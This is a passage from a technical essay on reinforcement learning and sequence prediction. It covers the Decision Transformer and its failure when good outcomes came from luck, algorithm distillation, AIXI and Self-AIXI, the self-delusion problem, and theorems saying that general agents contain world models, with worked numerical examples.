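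Current models also do not learn continually, although the gaps between updates are shrinking. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 reports a September 2026 discussion in which Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that Cursor tests a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates by imitation, models begin to lose general abilities they learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. This supports Sutton's view that continual learning needs new methods. Sutton believes the problem of forgetting can be solved, and in 2026 he founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning.

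### Pre-training as a starting point

Patel's main reply was that pre-training gives a model a prior over which approaches are reasonable, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. An untrained network that picks tokens at random from K2-Horizon's vocabulary would write any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁴ attempts, so it would practically never receive a reward.

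Even a model that succeeds occasionally learns slowly. A right-or-wrong reward carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it carries 0.08 bits on average, and at one in a million about 0.00002. In the discussion that 张 reports, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimated that mid-training on synthetic reasoning already takes a model about 80% of the way to where it ends up after reinforcement learning.

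Sutton rejected the idea that predicting text gives a model a prior. He said that prior knowledge is an early belief about the truth, and that predicting text involves no truth to have beliefs about. This seems wrong, because a policy can be a good starting point for earning a reward even if its training had nothing to do with that reward. This can be tested by counting how often the policy succeeds once the reward is introduced, and pre-trained models succeed often enough to learn from it.

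His historical argument is better. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then switch to experience, but that in practice they get locked into the human approach and others overtake them. AlphaZero fits this pattern, since it did better than AlphaGo without learning from human games.

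However, Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even random players see both outcomes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents of that period never moved from simulated games to open-ended real-world problems. One of their examples of learning from experience, the DeepMind program AlphaProof, reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

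No one yet knows whether an agent could acquire the same breadth without human text. In Sutton's own design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), an agent would set itself problems, learn skills that solve them and plan with those skills. 胡 reports that Sutton said in July 2026 that OaK could not yet be built.

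## The Decision Transformer and control by predicting trajectories

TD-Gammon and MuZero both learned to predict value and used those predictions to choose moves. In 2021, two research groups treated control as prediction more literally. Each trained a transformer to continue recordings of behaviour as if they were text, without TD learning or policy gradients.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the better known of the two systems. The system is designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions of its own. The recordings may come from a mediocre player, and the aim is to do better than that player.

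### Data, training and use

A recording lists states, actions and rewards. Chen and colleagues replaced each reward with the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Each step then consists of a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order.

Suppose an agent earns rewards of 0, 2 and 1 in a three-step game. The returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1, so the recording becomes 3, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 1, s₃, a₃. The transformer reads a window of recent steps (30 in most Atari games) and learns to predict each action from everything before it in the window, including the return-to-go. For button presses, the loss is the same cross-entropy that language models use. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in training it to predict the states or returns as well.

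When the model acts, nobody knows the future return, so the user supplies a desired one. If the user asks for a return of 3 and the first two actions earn a total of 2, the target for the third action is 1.

In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. When they conditioned the model on the highest plausible return from each node, it generated shortest paths, although its training data included no expert routes.

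Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the basic idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). The usual approach predicts rewards from actions, while upside-down reinforcement learning takes the reward as an input and predicts the action. Janner, Li and Levine introduced the other 2021 system, the Trajectory Transformer, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the Trajectory Transformer learns to predict every token in the recording, not only the actions. It then plans with beam search, a method from language processing that extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps the best. For text, these are usually the most probable ones, but the Trajectory Transformer keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Unlike the Decision Transformer, it therefore compares the consequences of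 different actions.

### Results against value-based methods

The main rival was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a TD method for recorded data. It deliberately keeps its value estimates low, because an agent that can't test its estimates may otherwise choose an action whose value it has simply overestimated. Chen and colleagues also compared the Decision Transformer with plain imitation, either of all the recordings or of the most successful ones:

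| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitating everything | Imitating the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Simulated movement, average of eight data sets | 56.1 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 56.7 |
| Key-to-Door, success rate | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

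The first four rows are Atari games, scored so that 100 matches a professional player. "The best" means the top 10% of the data, except in Key-to-Door, where it means the successful episodes.

In Key-to-Door, the agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. It earns a reward at the door only if it took the key. The training recordings came from random actions. CQL, which uses TD learning, has to pass the value of the key back one step at a time, and it did badly. The Decision Transformer's return-to-go links the final result directly to the first action. This direct link also explains why its performance barely dropped when Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of an episode. On one simulated hopping task, its score fell from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

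The last column makes the achievement look less impressive. Imitating only the better recordings worked just as well on the movement tasks and Key-to-Door, which suggests that the Decision Transformer was mostly finding good behaviour in its data and copying it. STaR did much the same in the parity task, with a model's own answers. On Atari, where there was much less data, the Decision Transformer could also learn something about the game from bad play, and it did far better than imitation of the top 10%.

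### One network for text and control

DeepMind used the same loss to train Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters, on both text and control. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned words, images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into one stream of inputs, and trained Gato on 604 tasks to predict the text and actions in that stream. Gato could then caption a photograph, play an Atari game or stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same parameters.

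Gato scored more than half as well as an expert on over 450 of the tasks. Reed and colleagues kept only training episodes that had earned at least 80% of the expert's return, rather than conditioning the model on a desired return. They usually began each test with a demonstration. Most of the episodes came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, so Gato was largely predicting behaviour that reward had already shaped.

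This is good evidence for the engineering version of the unification claim, but training on one kind of data did not always improve performance on the other. Reed and colleagues trained a smaller version of the model on text and images alone, then taught it new control tasks from a few demonstrations. Compared with a network that started from random parameters, it did no better at swinging up a pole on a cart and worse at an assembly task. It did better at collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, perhaps because the scenes looked more like photographs. In Atari boxing, the network that started from random parameters did better than every pre-trained one.

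### When a good outcome was luck

The Decision Transformer has a flaw that more data can't fix. Take a game with one choice. The gamble pays 10 or −10 with equal chance, and the safe option always pays 1. Suppose a player has chosen each option 50 times:

| Choice | Return | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 25 |
| Gamble | −10 | 25 |
| Safe option | 1 | 50 |

A model that has learned these frequencies and receives a target return of 10 will always gamble, because the agent gambled in every episode with that return. It will earn 0 on average. Its prediction is correct, but it is the wrong basis for choosing an action because it leaves out what usually happens when the agent gambles.

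Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, express this with Bayes' rule. If β is the policy that produced the recordings, a perfectly trained model that receives the target return R follows the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)}$$

It favours actions that often led to exactly R, whatever else they led to. It also favours actions that were common in the data.

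Here a target of 1 would fix the problem, although one would have to know that 1 was the right target. Sometimes no target works. Suppose a good action has a 90% chance of giving a reward of 1 and a bad one has a 10% chance, but the recorded player chose the good action only 10% of the time. Wins with the good action then make up 9% of episodes, and so do wins with the bad action. A model with a target of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, when always picking the good action would give 0.9, and with a target of 0 it does even worse.

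Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a target if and only if knowing that an episode met the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The condition fails in the example because knowing that the return was 10 raises the probability that the gamble succeeded from 50% to 100%.

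Their fix, called ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups. One network predicts the environment's next state using the group labels, and training adjusts the labels so that they don't improve its predictions. The labels then reflect how the agent acted rather than how lucky it was. ESPER replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. All the gambles would get a return of 0 and all the safe choices a return of 1, so a model given a target return of 1 would make the safe choice.

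Paster and colleagues tested this on a similar gamble in which the best possible average was 1. The Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while ESPER and CQL both averaged 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of the time, CQL 70% and ESPER 81%. Using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer.

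These group averages are estimates of value, so ESPER restores the value prediction that the Decision Transformer left out, but learns it from whole episodes rather than through TD updates.

A version of the same problem arises with language models. Many people who made a fortune by investing took large risks that happened to pay off. A model that accurately predicts what a billionaire investor would do next may therefore give bad financial advice. This is another reason to doubt Sutskever's idea of getting better-than-human answers by asking what an exceptional person would do, at least if the model's training text identifies exceptional people by their success.

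### How predictable the world has to be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a guarantee. With a suitable target, the gap between the best policy's expected return and the model's is at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2$$

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result. For each starting point, some share of the recorded episodes reaches the target, and α is the smallest of these shares. If the world is fully predictable (ε = 0) and the recordings include the best possible return from every starting point, the model is optimal.

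Even a little randomness weakens the guarantee quickly. If ε is 0.001 and α is 0.1, the gap over 10 steps is at most 1.3 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 130, more than the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on Atari games and movement tasks, which are nearly deterministic, so their results did not reveal this problem.

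Even in a fully predictable world, α can be tiny. In one of Brandfonbrener's examples, doing better than the recorded player in a game of H steps takes about 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion when H is 20, because episodes with a high enough return are rare. A TD method only needs each useful step to appear somewhere in the data.

### Joining good parts of different trajectories

Suppose some recorded trips start at A, pass through B and reach a dead end, for a return of 0. Others start at B and reach the goal, for a return of 1. The best route from A goes through B to the goal, but no recorded trip follows it. Trajectory stitching means building such a route from parts of the recorded trips.

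TD learning does this automatically. The trips that start at B raise its value, and the trips from A to B pass that value back to A. A return-conditioned model's training data contains no trip from A with a return of 1, so the model has no basis for responding to that target. A longer memory can make things worse. If the model's input at B includes the earlier step from A, it will head for the dead end, as the recorded trips from A did.

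Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated task. On the easier of two data sets, a return-conditioned network that was given only the current state did almost as well as the TD methods, while the Decision Transformer, which was also given the history, failed completely. The simpler network succeeded only because the most common action happened to lead towards the goal, and it failed as well when the researchers added recordings that went another way.

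TD methods did better than return conditioning on most of the standard benchmark data sets, by a wide margin in mazes where the recorded agent had wandered. Return conditioning did better on a small but good data set of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls stitching the central limitation of this approach and covers two variants that try to overcome it. The Q-learning Decision Transformer brings back TD learning, just as ESPER brings back average returns. It first learns values by a TD method, then uses them to correct the returns in the recordings. The Elastic Decision Transformer drops the earlier part of its history when that part was going badly, so it can switch to a better route.

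### Predicting how a learner improves

The Decision Transformer and Gato don't improve at a new task by trial and error without further training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, suspected that this was because the models' training data didn't show learning, or because their context was too short to include it. They trained a transformer on entire learning histories, from an agent's first clumsy attempts at a task to its last skilled ones.

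They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did. The transformer then learned to predict each action:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \,\middle|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here n indexes the tasks, o is the agent's current observation, and h is the history of observations, actions and rewards so far, which spans several episodes. This is next-token prediction applied only to the actions.

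Suppose the history shows an agent that reached its goal in 10% of recent episodes. In the training data, such agents usually do slightly better in the next episode, so the transformer must predict slightly better actions to be accurate. When it acts on its predictions, these better actions enter its context, and its next predictions improve again without any change to its parameters.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9×9 grid. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training. The transformer learned to solve new ones almost perfectly by trial and error. An otherwise identical model trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore. When Laskin and colleagues started both models with examples of mediocre play, the expert-trained model stayed at about that level, while the other improved until it was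 nearly optimal.

The transformer also learned faster than the algorithm it had imitated, although the algorithm performed slightly better in the end. The transformer was faster partly because researchers can skip episodes in the training histories. A model trained on every tenth episode learns to predict ten episodes' worth of improvement at a time. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) found that skipping too many episodes makes the learning unstable.

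These experiments are some of the best evidence for the unification claim. With the same network and loss, changing the data turned a model that copies behaviour into one that learns from reward. But the transformer learned how to improve from an algorithm designed to maximise reward, so prediction transferred that ability rather than creating it.

The method also needs a long context, because the model learned well only when its context held two to four episodes, and in many tasks a single episode is very long. An agent with a limited context loses access to its earlier attempts, and *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) tries to address this problem.

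### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed what the transformer predicts. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the optimal action in a given state from a set of interactions with an unknown task, even if those interactions come from poor or random play. The researchers know the optimal actions during training because they created the training tasks.

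The model explores even though this training has no explicit exploration objective. Suppose there are two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Before any play, the best prediction of the optimal action is 50% for each machine. After one win on the left machine, the chance that it is the better one is 80%, and after two wins it is 94%. If the model samples its actions from these predictions, it tries both machines at first and gradually settles on the better one.

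This is the same as posterior sampling, a well-studied method in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. It then picks each action with exactly the probability that the action is optimal:

$$M_\theta(a \mid s, D) = P(a^\star = a \mid s, D)$$

The left side is the model's prediction after seeing the data D, and a* is the optimal action. Lee and colleagues proved that the two methods behave identically under certain conditions. The model must match the training distribution perfectly, and in tasks with several steps it must also account for the actions it has already chosen in the current episode. The actions in D must depend only on what the player had observed. If an expert with inside knowledge chose them, they are clues to the answer, and a model that learns to rely on them may later wrongly treat its own actions as evidence.

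The explanatory version of the unification claim holds here under those conditions. Someone who knew only what the model had learned to predict could work out how it would behave, including how it would explore.

In experiments with five slot machines, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did as well as standard algorithms designed for the problem. In a dark room with an invisible goal, it received recordings of random play whose average return was 1.1, and it achieved a return of 61.5 on goals that had not appeared in training. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random recordings, because it learns to play somewhat better than the play in its context, rather than optimally. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer could also stitch routes together, working out a route to a third goal after seeing demonstrations of routes to two others.

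The difficulty is that someone has to know the optimal actions. Lee and colleagues got nearly the same results using actions from agents trained on each training task by reinforcement learning. This makes the method practical, but the actions the model learns to predict again depend on reward.

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extended this method beyond toy problems by training a model on hundreds of varied tasks. The model did clearly better on new tasks than an earlier large-scale version of Algorithm Distillation.

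### Robots trained by prediction

Many current robot models build on the same idea. Some, such as OpenVLA, adapt a network already trained on text and images, and treat the robot's movements as extra tokens. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses one kind of prediction for almost everything the robot has to learn. Its model learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording from the rest. It learns a policy by predicting hidden actions, and learns what an action will do by predicting the next camera image. It also learns to predict what the scene will look like when the task is finished, and which instruction the robot was following.

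The researchers trained the model on about 1.33 million recordings from 48 data sets. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in an average of 78.4% of attempts across four kinds of manipulation. On two simulated tasks, training on all four predictions worked better than training on actions alone when the researchers changed the instructions. The model can also propose several actions, predict the result of each and choose between them, although the benefit depends on how it combines its predictions.

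This partly answers Sutton's complaint that imitators don't learn what their actions will do, since predicting the next image after an action is what he means by a transition model. But the recordings come from other agents, and the robot does not learn from its own mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) addresses that gap the way language model developers do, by starting with a general robot policy that already succeeds some of the time and training it by reinforcement learning on the results of its own attempts.

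## AIXI and the difference between predicting actions and choosing them

Most of these systems learned to predict actions that someone had already chosen. An older paper, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), describes an ideal agent that predicts as well as possible and then chooses its own actions. Researchers now call this agent AIXI.

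### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI's predictions come from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Many computer programs print a sequence that begins 01010101. One repeats 01 forever, while another prints these eight digits and then only 1s. Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If the first program takes 10 bits and the second takes 15, the first gets 32 times as much weight. If these were the only two programs, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 32/33, or about 97%.

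The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program q. Feeding U random coin flips would give the same probabilities, because the flips produce any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>.

The method learns fast. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classic bound on its loss. If a program of K bits describes the true source, which may be random, the method's expected total loss is at most K bits more than that of a predictor who knew the source from the start. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the expected extra loss is at most 1,000 bits in total, even over a sequence of a billion digits.

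### Where AIXI chooses

AIXI uses this predictor to plan. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) puts the whole agent into one line:

$$a_k = \underbrace{\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]}_{\text{choice}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the present step and m is the last one. The right-hand part is Solomonoff's predictor, except that each program now takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards the agent would receive. The left-hand part adds up the rewards, averages over what might happen and picks the best action at each step. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) attributes AIXI's ability to plan to this alternation of maximising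 and summing.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the agent's history. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, going left gives a reward of 0.2 and going right gives none. Under the longer one, left gives none and right gives a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though the more probable program gives no reward for it.

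Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work out its weights exactly. Some programs run for ever without producing any more output, and no general method can identify them all. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this incomputability the model's major drawback. But AIXI still shows how prediction and choice combine when neither is limited by data or computing power. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making".

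AIXI's actions depend on the rewards it tries to maximize as well as on its predictions. Negating the rewards in the formula would make an agent that had learned to win at chess try to lose, without changing its predictions about the game. Someone who knew only what AIXI predicts could not work out what it will do, so the explanatory version of the unification claim fails for AIXI. The formula also contains no prediction of the agent's own actions. If anything, Hutter makes prediction a special case of acting, since one of the tasks he gives AIXI is to forecast a sequence and earn a reward for being right.

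### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI plans by searching through everything it could do later. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of that search with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a second predictor that learns from the agent's own past actions what it is likely to do next. The two agents differ in how they value an action:

$$\text{AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a) \qquad\qquad \text{Self-AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

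Q is the expected return after taking action a, given the history h and the environment predictor ξ. The star means that the agent assumes it will make the best possible choice at every later step, while ζ means that it assumes it will act as its self-model predicts. An agent using ζ takes the action with the highest expected return under that assumption, and its self-model learns from that action. MuZero similarly trains its policy to predict the results of its search.

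Suppose an agent can go right for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, or left to a fork where one branch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. AIXI goes left. If Self-AIXI's self-model predicts that the agent is equally likely to take either branch, Self-AIXI values going left at 0.5 and goes right. But if it reaches the fork, it will take the good branch, because it only has to compare the two immediate actions. The self-model learns from this choice, and Self-AIXI's estimate of the value of going left rises.

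Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's over time, provided the true environment is among those it considers. They also needed two assumptions about the self-model. The first is that the policies it considers include Self-AIXI's own. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is roughly that the agent's later choices are not much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Without this second assumption, an agent that always goes right may never learn how well it would choose at the fork, so it may go on undervaluing the left turn.

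Later work has addressed both assumptions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and Meulemans and colleagues each constructed a set of policies that includes the agent's own. But Meulemans and colleagues also showed that the off-policy condition fails for such agents when they use Solomonoff's weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random a small share of the time, and shows that the agent's return eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible. In the fork example, occasionally turning left at random would be enough to correct the agent's self-model.

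Self-AIXI can't be built either, but Catt and colleagues compared rough approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two. Catt and colleagues suggest that large language models could serve as the predictors in a practical version.

So prediction can replace nearly all of the planning, but Self-AIXI must still compare the actions available now. Without that comparison, it would predict the action it usually takes and then take it, with nothing to favour actions that bring more reward.

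### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, but Meulemans and colleagues merge the two. Their agent considers many possible "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything it perceives. A single model then predicts the whole sequence of actions and perceptions, much as Gato did with text and actions. Meulemans and colleagues note the resemblance to current large models.

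In this design, the agent's own action can be evidence about the world. Suppose two copies of the same AI system play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets none. Defecting yields 1 more point whatever the other copy does, so it is the right choice under standard game theory. But an agent that treats its choice as evidence about the other copy, and thinks the copy will match that choice with probability p, expects 2p points from cooperating and 3 − 2p from defecting. It therefore cooperates if p is above 75%.

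Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an agent's predictions become accurate if it gives at least some weight to the true universe, including itself. This condition, known as a grain of truth, is hard to meet. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can generate, and AIXI itself is not a program, so it does not consider any world that contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues avoided this problem by using a predictor that the programs under consideration can consult. They proved that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, though no ordinary program could be one.

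The agent still chooses by maximising expected return. In the version that plans without limit, planning ignores the model's predictions of the agent's own actions and uses only its predictions of what would follow from each possible action.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee that AIXI chooses well, because they are only certain to be accurate about what actually happens. For example, an agent that believes any change in its behaviour would be disastrous will never change, so nothing will contradict the belief. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy, however bad, there are beliefs that make it look optimal and that experience never contradicts. The taxi models that failed on detours had a similar weakness.

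### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Treating one's own actions as evidence can also go wrong in a more basic way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

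The model comes to predict the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a 50% chance. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty every time.

Now the model has to act for itself. It samples a box from its own prediction, say box 1, and adds that choice to its history. In its training data, the opened box always held the prize, so conditioning on the choice gives

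$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although its choice was random and it finds the frog half the time, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion.

The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, meaning something set from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. Researchers write this with the symbol "do". The expert's knowledge connected the choice to the prize, but it played no part in the model's choice, so that connection has to be left out:

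$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = \tfrac12$$

More generally, if θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent then observes, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\quad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The only difference is the term P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would have taken that action.

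This term can outweigh real evidence. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall:

| | Belief that machine 3 is the best |
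|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% |
| After a loss, treating the choice as an intervention | 8% |
| After a loss, conditioning on the choice | 33% |

With conditioning, losing on a machine makes the model more confident in it, because an expert would probably have had a good reason to play it. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled mainly on a wrong machine, and one of those played the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. With interventions, all three runs tried several machines and ended up mostly playing the best one. Choosing actions with interventions is posterior sampling, the method that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to imitate.

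More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already predicts the expert as well as possible without knowing θ. AIXI does not have this problem, because its programs take actions as inputs and it never treats them as evidence.

A similar problem can affect a language model trained on text by people who had information it lacks. A date given by a knowledgeable writer is probably right. When the model guesses a date, the guess enters its context in the same form, and the model may continue as if an informed person had written it. The Decision Transformer similarly treats its target return as evidence of how the episode will go.

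### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues train the model with a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes an action of its own, which is added to the history. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done, and the loss compares the model's prediction with this answer. Because the model chose its actions without knowing θ, it learns not to treat them as clues about θ. It learns to predict observations in the ordinary way.

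This still uses a prediction loss, so the delusion is evidence against one source of training data, not against prediction itself. But the expert has to be available during training, because a fixed set of recordings can't show what the expert would have done after an action that nobody took. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer gets a similar benefit when the player in its data has no inside knowledge. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts also helps, because those attempts don't come from someone who knew more than the model.

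In many tasks the problem hardly matters, because the agent's observations soon reveal the hidden fact and its own actions then have little effect on what it believes. For example, labelling each box with its contents would remove the delusion completely.

Ortega's advice seems to contradict Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents condition on their own actions. Who is right depends on how the action is linked to the world. With the twins, the same program produces both choices, so each is evidence about the other. With the boxes, the choice was linked to the prize's location through knowledge that the model doesn't have. An agent that considers both possibilities can learn which situation it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it somehow always picks the right box and a 50% chance that it is guessing. It starts out 75% confident of finding the prize. The first time it finds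 a frog instead, it can rule out that it always picks correctly, and its confidence drops to 50%. The convergence proof relies on this kind of correction. Because the correction requires repeated experience, it can't help an agent that gets only one try.

### What a general agent must be able to predict

Hutter built a model of the environment into AIXI. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, however it was trained.

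The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states must stay the same over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

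$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Longest sequence of subgoals (n) | Largest error when P is 50% | Largest error when P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

If the goals are long enough, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must contain an accurate model. But the last column shows that the model may contain little information about rare events, since an error of 1.5 points is larger than the probability of such an event.

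The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices between alternative goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. With its first move, the agent must commit to having the door open either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and it succeeds if that happens. Its choice shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the test with 31, 32 and so on finds the number at which its choice switches, which gives an estimate of the probability. A less competent agent may switch at slightly the wrong number, which is why the error depends on δ.

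Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues proved, however, that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step without it being possible to infer anything about the environment's transition probabilities from its policy. An agent with a single purpose can also leave much of the environment out of its model, as MuZero does.

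The theorem reverses the direction of Sutskever's argument that predicting well requires knowledge of the world. Richens and colleagues argue that competence at many goals requires the ability to predict. The model they recover is a transition model in Sutton's sense, because it predicts what an action will do. In the two-box example, the expert's imitator has the wrong transition model, because it expects to find the prize in whichever box it opens.

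However, the theorem shows only that someone could extract the information from the policy by questioning the agent. It does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that a probe would find one in its activations. It also doesn't apply to a network that predicts text without pursuing goals. In most real tasks, unlike those in the theorem, the agent can't observe the whole situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such tasks.

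## Reinforcement Pre-Training and next-token prediction as a reward task

Since 2025, several groups have turned next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task by rewarding language models for correct predictions, as Hutter proposed for AIXI. *Self-Improving Training &amp; Thinking* (2026) explains that researchers tried moving reinforcement learning to earlier stages of training because it had improved reasoning so much at the end.

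### One token as one action

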